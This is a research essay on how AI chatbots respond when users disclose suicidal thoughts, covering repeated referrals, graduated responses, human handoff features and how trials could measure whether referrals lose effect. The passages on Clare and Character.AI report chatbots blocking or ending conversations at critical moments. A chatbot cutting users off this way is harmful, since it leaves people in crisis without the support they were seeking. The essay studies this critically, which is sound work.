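Each step after the initial referral pushes someone toward help just after they have said they probably won't use it. Neither trial found that this irritated people. Nearly 75% of the Koko users who answered the survey said KokoBot had done a good job of helping them, with no clear difference between the groups. In the Dutch trial, people who read a tailored message were slightly more satisfied than those who read the general advice. The people who left may have been the annoyed ones, but following up on a reluctant answer did no visible harm among those who stayed. This is some of the best evidence that a second attempt needn't backfire if it responds to what the person said.

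Both trials tested a single round of the procedure and measured the result within minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about a fifth attempt. ResourceBot repeated a barrier reduction intervention over two weeks, but no use of crisis services was reported even at the beginning, so there was no effect that could decline.

The mechanisms described earlier imply different outcomes for tailored referrals. Because the message depends on the user's answer, it should stay informative for longer than a fixed paragraph, at least while the answers change. But a person who fears the police in March probably still fears them in May and will get the same reply, which by then contains nothing new. A tailored message can therefore become as redundant as the repeated medical reminders in Ancker's study.

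Repeatedly asking a user why they won't seek help could be worse than repeating a scripted referral. A user who has explained why they won't call, and is asked again the next night as if for the first time, can tell that nobody was listening. A scripted referral doesn't give the impression that anyone is. A chatbot with no memory of earlier chats would repeat the question this way if its developer added it to every referral.

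A chatbot that remembered earlier conversations could mention that the user had been worried about the police last time and ask whether that was still the main problem. If the user had since tried the text line and waited forty minutes, the wait would be a new barrier that needs a different response. But a record of why someone won't seek help during a suicidal crisis is extremely sensitive, and some users already wonder where their disclosures go, so the chatbot could ask before storing it.

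## Graduated responses and handing the user to a person

A graduated response changes the referral itself, whereas a barrier question changes what the chatbot does after someone turns a referral down. The chatbot adjusts its reply to how much danger the user seems to be in, much as some hospitals rank their alerts by severity. Someone who feels low after a bad day wouldn't see a crisis line. If someone says they intend to kill themselves tonight, the chatbot would try to connect them with a person straight away.

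The Columbia scale, which Nepal and colleagues used to write their opening statements, is an obvious basis for the grading. Its short screening version has six questions. The first is whether the person has wished to be dead or not to wake up, and the second is whether they have thought about killing themselves. Anyone who says yes to the second gets three more: whether they have thought about how, whether they have had some intention of acting, and whether they have a plan they intend to carry out. Everyone gets the last question, which is whether they have ever done or prepared to do anything to end their life, and whether that was in the past three months.

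Many services treat a yes to only the first one or two questions as low risk. They treat having thought about a method, or having acted more than three months ago, as moderate risk, and an intention, a plan or a recent attempt as high risk.

### A ladder for a chatbot

No chatbot company appears to have published a full set of graduated responses. The set below is an untested illustration that combines the Columbia questions with advice from Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. She told Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that a chatbot should first work out how urgent the situation is, then push harder for human contact the more distressed the user is. Each step aims for what *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* defines as a responsible response, one that makes the user more ready to do something helpful and draws them away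 from anything harmful.

| What the user has disclosed | What the chatbot asks | Crisis line | If the user declines | When it stops repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, no mention of death | What happened and, if they sound hopeless, whether they have thought about suicide | Not named | Nothing to decline | Nothing to repeat |
| A wish to be dead | Whether they have thought about killing themselves | Named once, with what happens on contact | Asks why, answers, and suggests someone they know | After that answer, for the rest of the conversation |
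| Thoughts of suicide, but no method or intention | Whether they have thought about how, intend to act, or have tried before | Named, with texting and online chat as options | Asks why and offers to help write a safety plan | After one more mention near the end |
| Thoughts about how, or an attempt over three months ago | Whether they intend to act, and who is nearby | One-tap button stays on screen | Helps them contact someone and make their surroundings safer | Raises it again only when something changes |
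| An intention, a plan or a recent attempt | Whether they are safe now, and whether anyone is with them | Offers to connect them at once and names emergency services | Keeps talking and offers another route to a person | When someone is with them or the danger has clearly eased |

A safety plan is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping, and people to contact. The chatbot should escalate its response as soon as the user discloses something more serious, but de-escalate slowly. The Koko trial suggested that the chatbot shouldn't treat a user's denial as conclusive.

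### One user and two systems

In an invented example, a user who has just lost her job tells a chatbot that she feels useless and that nothing will get better. A system that shows a fixed message whenever someone mentions suicide wouldn't show it here, because she hasn't mentioned suicide. A chatbot that uses graduated responses asks about the job, then asks whether she has thought about suicide. She says no, so it doesn't name a crisis line.

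A user writes that she wishes she could fall asleep and not wake up. A chatbot with a fixed script gives her the number for 988, and when she answers that she doesn't want to call anyone, it repeats the same message. A chatbot with graduated responses asks whether she is thinking of killing herself, explains that she can text 988 instead of calling, and asks what puts her off. When she says she is afraid of the police, it tells her that crisis lines rarely send them, and then goes back to talking with her about her job.

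On Wednesday she wants help with an application. If the first system still reads Tuesday's messages, the paragraph may appear a third time, below her cover letter. The other chatbot asks how her night went and helps her with the letter.

At 1 a.m. on Friday she writes that she has been thinking about suicide and how she would do it. The fixed message appears, and she recognizes it from the first line. This step of the ladder has different questions, so the chatbot asks whether she intends to act tonight and who is nearby. She answers that she doesn't and that her sister is asleep in the next room. The chatbot shows a button for texting 988 and helps her decide what to say when she wakes her sister.

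By Saturday she says she was being dramatic. The first system is silent because she hasn't mentioned suicide. The second chatbot moves down only one step, asks again about her thoughts, and suggests writing a safety plan while she is calmer.

The example is a favorable case for graduated responses, because she answers every question honestly and the chatbot understands her and remembers the whole week. If she had written on Friday only that she was "back to thinking about Tuesday", the chatbot might have mistaken this for the same passive wish, decided that she had already declined help, and left the number out. A crude system that reacted to any hint of suicide would at least have shown it to her.

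### When the rating is wrong

Risk ratings are least reliable at intermediate levels, where they would matter most. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that general-purpose chatbots systematically misjudge intermediate risk. A detector may do well on a test that barely measures this problem. The makers of Sona, a mental health chatbot, tested its detector on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only two of 309 safe ones. But the safe group excluded conversations with weaker warning signs, so the test left out the cases that are hardest to rate.

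A correct risk rating can also go out of date within the hour. Whiteside describes acute suicidal states as brief and narrowing, and says people in them don't realize how different they may feel in a few hours. Risk can rise just as quickly, so someone the chatbot rated low risk at dinner may be in danger by midnight without typing anything in between.

Some clinical guidance rejects this kind of sorting. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for health services in England, told clinicians not to use risk scales or sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. This criticism applies less to a chatbot that graduates its responses according to what the user has just disclosed, without trying to predict suicide. It still applies if the chatbot withholds a referral because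 the user seems to be at low risk, since the chatbot is then deciding who gets help.

A simple calculation shows how much a ladder has to gain to make up for its mistakes. Let *F* be the chance that a fixed referral leads a person in serious danger to contact help, and let *L* be the chance when the chatbot places them correctly and gives the stronger response. If it places a share *m* of them too low and shows them nothing, the ladder does better only when:

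> (1 − *m*) × *L* > *F*

If the chatbot assigns one person in five to the wrong level of response, the stronger response has to be at least 25% more effective than the fixed one to make up for those errors (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). The Koko trial found a relative gain of 23% from asking about barriers, which would fall just short. Nobody has measured the error rate or the gain for a general-purpose chatbot.

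### How Therabot brings in staff

The last step in a graduated response, handing the user to a person, depends on someone being available. Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, has had staff supporting it since its first trial. A separate model checks each conversation for signs of danger. When it finds them, three things happen, as Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. A flashing button lets the user connect directly to 988, the Crisis Text Line or 911. A member of the care team calls or texts the user to assess them and, if necessary, find them more intensive care. Meanwhile, Therabot continues the conversation and generates a reply acknowledging the danger instead of using a standard paragraph.

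The user can ignore both the button and the phone and keep talking to Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project and led the Bing study described earlier, told Hepburn he would rather people kept using something they were already willing to use. He thinks shutting down the conversation could have serious consequences. He also said the detector sometimes reacts when a person talks about death but doesn't intend to act.

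Other developers have chosen to stop the conversation. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that most crisis protocols direct users to outside services, but one app, Clare, also blocks further use. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a bill that defines a "crisis interruption pause", in which a companion chatbot would stop replying to break up the user's rumination and encourage them to turn to people. That might work for someone with a friend nearby, but for someone alone at night it ends the only conversation they are having. Another review, *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, cites a study in which safety features harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

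Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The control group had 104 people, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), which leaves 106 with access to the chatbot. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct bad replies, such as medical advice. If each safety concern involved a different person, staff contacted about one user in seven over safety.

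That workload is manageable for a research team with about a hundred users. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't show whether the calls helped or whether the button alone would have worked as well.

### What the large companies offer

None of the big general-purpose chatbots has a care team like Therabot's. Their most common way to hand a user to a person is a button that opens a call, text or chat with a crisis line. Google added one to Gemini in April 2026. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "Help is available" panel for users who may need mental health information, and a one-touch connection to a hotline for a possible suicide or self-harm crisis. Once the hotline connection appears, it stays available for the rest of the conversation. Easier access is of little use if nobody answers, and Google also promised $30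 million over three years to help crisis hotlines expand.

A button saves the user from copying a number into a phone. That may help a lot, because most people who clicked on the 2019 hotline ad never called. It won't help users who are reluctant to call for reasons other than effort.

Claude also offers a direct call or text to 988, according to Common Sense Media (2026), which tested it with accounts posing as teenagers. The testers found that Claude "holds firm" when users push back or try to change the subject. Nepal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 dropped its referrals almost at once, but they tested a different version without the app's banner. The model also kept asking about safety, which testers could reasonably describe as holding firm. Anthropic now also points users to a safety plan on Koko's website that takes about five minutes to fill in. Nothing from the Claude conversation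 goes to Koko or to the helplines. People can complete the plan while waiting for a crisis line to answer, and it gives users who don't want to talk to a stranger another option.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude offers resources "without being overbearing" in longer conversations. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The score also covers other behavior, such as asking clarifying questions, so it doesn't show how often either model was overbearing.

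OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced a feature that goes further by contacting someone the user knows. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read the chat, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its goal. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that suicide came up and asking them to check in. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the message never includes any of the chat and that the feature is not an emergency service.

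Telling the user first is considerate, and it may prompt some people to reach out before anyone else does. It also gives a person who doesn't want to be found time to send the contact a reassuring text so that they don't step in.

The feature does nothing for anyone who hasn't set it up. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter and several colleagues who used ChatGPT had never seen the app mention it. A producer who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked, the chatbot's voice mode at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode. It also said it had seen "good adoption" but gave no number. Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins researcher, thought OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

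People in peer support groups that Whiteside runs had asked for something similar in focus groups, but they already knew that contact with others helped them. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never spoken about their suicidal thoughts may be less willing to sign up, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. If so, the users who enroll will tend to be those who would have called a friend anyway.

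Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes alerts that go to a contact the teenager doesn't choose. If a teenager under parental supervision on Instagram seems to be at risk in a chat with Meta AI, a person reviews the chat and Meta alerts the parent. In ambiguous cases, the company prefers to send the alert. The alerts began in four countries, including the United States, and are due in the rest of the world by the end of the year. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager using Meta AI appears to be at imminent risk. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals last year. That is the only large usage figure any of these companies has published for a handoff, and it covers social media posts, not chatbot conversations. Meta doesn't say how many of those people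 were in danger or what happened to them.

Character.AI's current system is harder to establish because searches found no recent description of it by the company. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company would show a pop-up for the suicide lifeline when it detected certain language. When Hepburn tried the app in June 2025, it stopped the conversation, showed a help button, and let users continue only if they avoided certain words. The block seemed to respond to vocabulary more than to meaning. It therefore gave users a reason to stop mentioning suicide, while a graduated response depends on them continuing to mention it.

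None of the five companies appears to offer a live transfer, in which the chatbot stays with the user until a counselor has answered. Hospitals call this a warm handoff. In MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health argues that companies should build such handoffs, since there is little evidence that displaying 988 works. Whiteside suggests the chatbot could share steps for getting through the next ten minutes while the user is on the line with 988. If the user agrees, the chatbot could also send the counselor a short summary so that the user doesn't have to explain everything again.

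### What follow-up contact achieves

Health care offers better evidence on follow-up than on transfers. The best known study, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* by Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom (2001), involved 843 people who had been in hospital because of depression or suicidal thoughts and had then refused or dropped out of treatment. Half got short letters that expressed concern and asked for nothing, at least four a year for five years. Fewer of them died by suicide. The difference was clear in the first two years and later faded.

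These "caring contacts" are evidence against the idea that repeating an unrequested message necessarily weakens its effect. Unlike crisis banners, though, the letters came months apart, were from a staff member the patient had met, and made no request that the patient could refuse.

Follow-up calls have some support too. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for veterans. Staff at some of the hospitals helped patients write a safety plan and phoned them after they went home. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients had suicidal behavior on record, compared with 5.3% at the other hospitals. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, and we can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the plan. Like the callers Gould's team interviewed, these patients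 had already been in contact with a service before anyone followed up.

The closest test with chatbot users comes from Sona. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, had clinicians phone users who reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. In a second group, the clinicians also responded to signs of suicidal thinking in the conversations themselves. Everyone who screened positive on the questionnaire immediately saw a notice with 988 and a message saying somebody would be in touch. Clinicians first tried to reach users after a median of five minutes in the first group and seven in the second.

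Most flagged users didn't answer the clinicians, who reached 25 of 81 (31%) in the first group and 73 of 172 (42%) in the second, where they could also send texts. Texting may explain less of the improvement than it seems to, because the second group was flagged repeatedly over a month, which gave the clinicians several chances to reach the same person. They made contact after 98 of 284 alerts (35%), only slightly above the first group's 31%. When the clinicians emailed crisis resources to the 56 people they had missed in the first group, two replied.

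Of the 56 people who missed a call, 48 had at least one more conversation with Sona. Some of them may have been avoiding the clinicians, but the chatbot could still ask them questions. That is a reason to let the chatbot continue the assessment when a callback fails.

One of the 75 people who completed a clinician's risk assessment was in immediate danger. The clinicians had tried to reach this person by phone, text and email after the first alert and got no reply. After a second alert a month later, the person answered a text and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. A system that allowed only one attempt per user would have missed the most serious case in the study.

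### What a handoff costs

Even brief human contact takes a lot of staff time. If each of the estimated 1.5 million ChatGPT users at possible risk each week needed only 15 minutes with a trained person, that would take 375,000 hours a week. This is more than 9,000 full-time jobs, not counting extra cover for nights and holidays. Sona's second group had clinicians on duty around the clock, but only on weekdays, and eight of its 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. A ladder of responses makes human contact more practical by reserving it for the highest step, but doing so makes the ratings matter even more.

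Clinicians may also spend much of their work on people who already have help. Among the Sona users whom clinicians reached, 62 of 98 were already receiving mental health care. Glasner and colleagues suggest involving the person's own therapist where that is safe, since sending someone to emergency services could damage trust.

Getting users' consent to a call takes more than a line in the terms of service. Seven Sona users were interviewed after a clinician had contacted them. They mostly appreciated the call, but several were surprised by it, including some who remembered reading that it might happen. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had phoned unexpectedly. Another wanted a full page at sign-up that said plainly, "we might call you if we think it's necessary." The interviews probably missed the people who minded most, because they wouldn't have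 answered the phone or volunteered to be interviewed.

The alert may also go to the wrong person. An adult on ChatGPT picks someone they trust, but a teenager on Instagram can't choose which parent gets the alert. Some teenagers are in distress because of a parent, and Meta's human reviewers can more easily catch a misread chat than judge whether the teenager's home is safe.

Involving the police is the most serious step. In the Sona case, the person declined to write a safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach their emergency contact. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and local police made the visit. The person denied wanting to die, received information about local services, and didn't go to hospital. This was the only one of 365 alerts that led to emergency contact. Whiteside and other suicide prevention specialists have asked chatbot companies to avoid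 responses that rely on policing or confinement. The clinician's decision is still easy to defend, given what the person had disclosed.

Users who expect such a visit may hide their thoughts, as therapy clients do. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that their warning about clinician contact may have led some participants to underreport. They suggest reserving direct contact for the most serious disclosures. This would reassure people with milder thoughts, but it would also make it easier to predict which answers lead to contact. A user who knows that admitting to a plan brings a phone call can deny having a plan, and the chatbot will then place them on a lower step with less protection.

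### The case for keeping the number in view

A visible route to help avoids many of these problems because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's judgment of the user. It works for a person who denied having a plan, or whose mood collapsed an hour after the last message. The company doesn't have to store records of users' suicidal thoughts or pay a clinician to read them, and a user who distrusts the chatbot doesn't have to tell it anything more. Whiteside wants responses matched to urgency, but also wants the chatbot to remind users whenever suicidal thoughts come up that it is a machine and that human connection matters.

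A chatbot can keep a crisis link available without repeating the referral message. A paragraph that interrupts each reply can provoke the resentment described earlier, while users can ignore a button at the edge of the screen until they want it. The button may be too easy to ignore, since clinicians in the neurology trial hardly ever acted on a small notice at the side of the screen.

Showing everyone a help link makes a ladder safer, even if the link has little effect. In the earlier calculation, a chatbot that misplaced one person in five and showed them nothing needed a stronger response that was 25% better than the fixed message. If misplaced users still saw a link with half the effect of the fixed message, the stronger response would need to be only 12.5% better. With a link a tenth as effective, it would need to be 22.5% better. The chatbot should therefore always show the link and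 use the ladder only to choose what to add to it. Gemini's button comes close to this because it stays once it has appeared, but it appears only after the system has recognized a crisis. A help link in the same place from the first message would cover the users whom the detector misses.

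## How to measure whether repeated referrals lose effect

A chatbot that always displays a help link can still add a fuller message when someone mentions suicide. To find out whether that message still has an effect the tenth time it appears, a company would probably start with its usage logs. The logs would almost certainly show a decline in uptake, but this would be very weak evidence that the message had lost its effect, because uptake also falls when the people most willing to call leave first.

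Suppose 1,000 users keep triggering referrals. Half of them have a 30% chance of responding to each referral and half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change. Anyone who responds gets help and stops appearing in the logs.

| Showing | Willing users left | Reluctant users left | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 500 | 500 | 17.5% |
| 2nd | 350 | 475 | 15.6% |
| 3rd | 245 | 451 | 13.8% |
| 10th | 20 | 315 | 6.5% |

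Uptake falls by almost two-thirds, although no individual has changed. The decline looks like habituation because it is steepest at the start, at nearly two percentage points per showing, then slows to half a point by the tenth, and uptake would eventually level off at 5%. A habituation curve would fit these figures well even though habituation did not cause the decline.

Following only the users who saw all ten referrals doesn't help. Users leave once they respond, so anyone who saw all ten did not respond to the first nine. Uptake in this group would therefore seem to jump from zero to 6.5% at the tenth referral.

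Logs can also mislead in the opposite direction, because the people who see the most referrals are often those in the most danger. Suppose users in serious danger see eight referrals a month and other users see one. Suppose also that 4% of the first group and 0.5% of the second would contact a crisis line that month whatever the chatbot did. In the logs, people who saw eight referrals would be eight times as likely to make contact, which would make repetition look very effective. That group might also have more suicide attempts, which would make repetition look harmful. A company could try to adjust for danger, but it would have to use its own detector's ratings, which are often wrong.

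### Comparing two versions at the same showing

A fairer test gives two versions of the message to similar people at the same point. Let version A be the full message and version B a small link to the same crisis line. Among users who reach the *n*th showing, chance decides which version each one gets:

> *D*(*n*) = share who contact help after version A − share who contact help after version B

The message has lost effect if *D*(10) is smaller than *D*(1) for the same people. If version B were no message, *D*(*n*) would equal *e*(*n*), the effect of the *n*th referral defined earlier. With a small link as version B, *D*(*n*) measures only what the full message adds to the link.

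Whether repeated referrals appear to lose effect can depend on whether two versions are compared by difference or by ratio. If 10% of users reach help after the first showing of version A and 8% after the first showing of version B, and those rates are 5% and 4% at the tenth showing, the difference has halved but the ratio is still 1.25. The difference seems better for a company deciding what to display, because it shows how many more people reach help.

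Statisticians call this kind of quantity a causal excursion effect. Qian, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain that it describes the effect of a brief departure from the schedule a person has been following. The effect therefore depends on that schedule. Someone who gets a prompt every other day may still respond to the next one, while someone who gets four a day may have stopped caring.

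If a chatbot trial shows the full message at random on half of all occasions, a user who reaches the tenth occasion has seen it only four or five times before, on average, while an ordinary user would have seen it nine times. The trial could therefore easily underestimate how much the message loses effect with repetition in normal use.

### Randomizing every showing

A micro-randomized trial estimates *D*(*n*) by randomizing each person many times, once on each occasion when a message could appear. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues introduced the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* to help developers work out when and where phone prompts help. In a chatbot, the software would choose at random between the two versions each time it detected a disclosure, then record what the user did over the next day. Because the choice is random, a user's willingness to call can't influence which version appears,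 so the researchers don't need an accurate theory of why people call crisis lines.

The best-known example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to move more. Five times a day for six weeks, it randomized whether to send an activity suggestion, with a 60% chance of sending one, and counted the person's steps over the next half hour. It skipped occasions when the person seemed to be driving, was already walking, or had switched the suggestions off.

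Over the whole trial, a suggestion raised the step count by about 14%, and the data were just compatible with no effect. But that average concealed a large change. When Qian and colleagues analyzed data from 37 participants, they estimated the effect on the logarithm of the step count as:

> 0.507 − 0.018 × days since the start

Converted back into steps, this is an increase of about 66% on the first day and 16% on the 21st, and a decrease of about 21% on the 42nd. The decline in the effect was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). The evidence that suggestions eventually made people walk less is weaker, because the model assumed that the effect changed in a straight line over time. If the effect had fallen to zero in the fourth week and stayed there, the fitted line could still have dropped below zero.

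HeartSteps shows that a prompt can lose its effect within weeks, even among people who volunteered for it, but it doesn't show why. Participants may have habituated, found the suggestions a burden, or lost their initial enthusiasm for the app. Ignoring advice to take a short walk is also very different from ignoring a referral during a crisis.

A trial of Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, found no clear decline in the effect of repeated messages. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 349 users to get a standard message, a new message, or none at 8 p.m. each day for 30 days. Users opened the app within an hour on 13.1% of evenings when they got the standard message, 12.2% when they got a new one, and 3.6% when they got none. After adjustment, a message made users 3.5 times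 as likely to open the app.

That ratio shrank by an estimated 0.7% a day, with a confidence interval from a 2.5% fall to a 1.2% rise. Over the month, the effect could have halved or grown by about 40%. Bell and colleagues had planned to recruit 1,200 people to detect a change over time, but they got too few downloads and had to stop before another trial began. The lack of a significant change mostly means that the trial was too small to tell whether the effect changed.

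Bell and colleagues also tested habituation more directly. Because the previous day's messages had been randomly assigned, they could compare people who had received one with people who hadn't. A new message made people 3.45 times as likely to open the app if they had received one the day before and 3.65 times as likely if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A chatbot trial could use the same method over a longer period, for example by comparing users who by chance got the full message on eight of their last nine occasions with users who got it on three.

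### When people leave during the trial

Randomizing every showing doesn't entirely remove the problem with the logs. Suppose the willing users in the earlier example respond to the full message 30% of the time and the small link 20% of the time, while the reluctant users respond to both 5% of the time. At the first showing, the full message's response rate is five percentage points higher than the link's. If responders leave, only about one in nine remaining users is willing by the tenth showing, and the difference shrinks to 1.1 points even though the message's effect on each person hasn't changed.

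The best solution is to keep people in the trial after they respond. Someone who texts a crisis line in March may confide in the chatbot again in May, and the software can randomize that occasion too. If all 1,000 users stayed, the advantage would still be five points at the tenth showing. HeartSteps largely avoided the problem because people who went for a walk remained in the study. Some chatbot users will leave anyway, and researchers can give more weight to the remaining users who resemble them, but this works only if the researchers know why people left.

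Researchers could also usefully randomize people to different policies for the whole trial. Bell and colleagues assigned separate groups to a daily message or no messages. People typically quit the app after 11 days with the daily message and 7 days without messages, a difference that could have been due to chance. A prompt that works well within the hour may therefore do little over a month. For chatbots, one group could get the full message at every disclosure, and another could get it once, followed by the small link. Comparing the groups' total contact with crisis lines over three months would show which policy worked better, even if the reason remained unknown.

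### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 8% of users contact help after one version and 10% after the other. By the usual standards, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. The standard formula gives:

> people per version = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

A common correction for small counts raises this to about 3,300.

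Detecting a change in the difference is harder. To detect whether the two-point advantage disappeared between the first showing and the tenth, researchers would have to compare four groups, one for each version at each showing. Each group adds random error, so each would need about twice as many people, or about 25,000 in total. If the advantage only halved, the trial would need about 100,000. It would have to start with more if many people left before their tenth showing.

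Even 8% may be optimistic for phone calls. The hotline ad described earlier produced calls in 0.61% of showings. A trial would need about 46,000 people per version to detect a message that produced a quarter more calls, and about 350,000 in total to detect the loss of that advantage. OpenAI could probably find that many among ChatGPT's users. A small company would have to pool its data with others or measure something more common than a call.

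A micro-randomized trial needs fewer people because each one takes part many times. In *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, Lin and Qian (2026) calculated how many users the Drink Less app would need to detect a difference between its two kinds of message. Users were 3.27 and 3.62 times as likely to open the app after these messages as after no message, or on roughly 11.8% and 13.0% of evenings. The trial would need 1,197 people over 30 days, who would receive about 10,800 messages of each kind. If each person took part only once, the simple formula above would give close to 10,800 people per version. In this case, another evening with the same user therefore provides about as much information as an evening with a new user.

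A chatbot trial wouldn't reduce the number of people needed as much. Drink Less could send a message every evening, but a chatbot can give a referral only after a disclosure, and most users may make only one or two. Lin and Qian advise planners to assume a constant effect unless they have good reason to expect otherwise. Planners can't assume this when testing whether the effect fades, and in most of the cases Lin and Qian examined, allowing for a changing effect increased the number of people needed.

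### Telling the causes apart

If *D*(*n*) does fall, a company still has to find out why. It can vary one feature at a time and see which change restores the response:

| Suspected cause | What the trial varies | Result that would support it | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A rest from the message, or a new look with the same words | Response recovers | The user's danger may change during the rest |
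| False alarms | How often the detector is wrong over several weeks | The same message works better after a clear disclosure | Fewer false alarms also mean fewer messages |
| Reactance | Whether the chatbot offers a choice or tells the user to call | Offering a choice restores response and reduces anger | A choice may also contain new information |
| Selection | Which version the same person gets on each occasion, with responders kept in the trial | The decline disappears | Some people will leave anyway |

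The false-alarm test needs the most care because, as with the hospital alerts, dropping useless messages raises average uptake even if nobody's trust has changed. Researchers would have to look only at clear disclosures and compare users who had seen the same number of referrals but different proportions of false alarms.

A test for reactance should name the same services in both versions of the referral. One version might say "please call 988 now" and the other might ask whether the user would rather text, call, or keep talking for a few minutes first. If the second version named an additional service, an improvement could mean that people preferred that service.

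Repeated referrals may lose effect for several reasons at once, and a trial can test more than one change in the same people. The company could randomly give half the messages a new look and independently choose half to offer a choice, so about a quarter would have both. If the new look restored some of the response and the choice restored more, the company would have evidence for both explanations. If a change failed, that would be weaker evidence against its explanation, because the new look, for example, might not have been different enough to notice.

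### Which outcomes to count

California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issue, but this number measures only a company's output. It would rise if the detector raised more false alarms, and a company that reduced false alarms would seem to be doing less for its users.

Taps on a link are only a slightly better measure. In ResourceBot's trial, participants could open a list of crisis services at any time. Coppersmith and colleagues recorded 199 selections from the list over two weeks, but participants reported only one call to a crisis line in that time. Some may have been exploring the app, and others may have made calls they didn't report, but taps were clearly a poor guide to whether people contacted a crisis service. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (2026), a trial in people with high blood pressure, similarly found that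 notifications increased app use but didn't make participants more active or reduce their salt intake in the short term.

The measured effect also depends on how long after the message responses are counted. In the Drink Less trial, a message made opening the app 3.5 times as likely within an hour but only 1.26 times as likely within 24 hours. Some of the people it prompted would have opened the app later anyway. For a crisis referral, a short window might instead underestimate the effect if, as suggested earlier, some people wait until the next morning to text. A day seems a sensible minimum. If a second referral appears during that day, the analysis has to account for it to avoid attributing its effect to the first.

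Connected contacts, in which a counselor answers and the two people exchange at least a few words, are a better outcome measure than calls started. A company should record unanswered calls separately, because the message may have led someone to call even if the line was busy. I think connected contact within a day is the best main outcome for a trial, since it is what the referral is meant to produce and happens often enough to measure.

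Researchers should also ask users about their distress a day and a week later, because calls aren't the final goal and a version that produced more of them could also make those who didn't call feel worse. Missing responses are a serious problem for these surveys. People may be most likely to miss a survey when their risk is highest (*Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, 2026). If one version upset people so much that they stopped answering, it could look harmless or even helpful. Researchers should therefore compare response rates between versions as well as the answers themselves.

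Continued disclosure is the outcome companies are most likely to overlook. A user who stops mentioning suicide may have recovered or may have learned to keep quiet, and the chat logs look the same in both cases. A separate survey could help distinguish the two. If users who got the full message disclosed less to the chatbot but reported just as much suicidal thinking in the survey, the message had probably discouraged some of them from telling the chatbot.

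Suicide attempts and deaths matter most, but they are too rare for most trials to detect a difference between messages. If one participant in 1,000 attempted suicide during the trial and a better message prevented a tenth of those attempts, the trial would need about 1.5 million people per message to detect the effect. Researchers should still record any attempts they learn of, because a large increase would be a reason to stop the trial.

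### Finding the conversations that the detector missed

Counting a chatbot's referrals can't show how often users evade its crisis detector, because successful evasion triggers no referral. Someone has to read a sample of the conversations that the detector didn't flag.

Suppose the detector left a million conversations unflagged. Reading a random sample of them would be wasteful because nearly all would be about recipes or homework. A second, more sensitive AI model could instead pick out 20,000 that might contain a disclosure. If clinicians read 1,000 of those and found 25 disclosures, the 20,000 would contain about 500. They would also have to sample the other 980,000. If they read 4,000 of those and found none, the true rate there could still be as high as about 0.075%, or 735 more missed disclosures. The company would then know that its detector had missed about 500 disclosures and might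 have missed more than 1,200.

A language model could do much of the reading if people checked its work. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, a model coded more than 41,000 chatbot replies and agreed with a human rater 90.9% of the time on a sample of 100. But these codes covered explicit statements, such as advice to call someone. Hidden distress is much harder for both clinicians and models to recognize.

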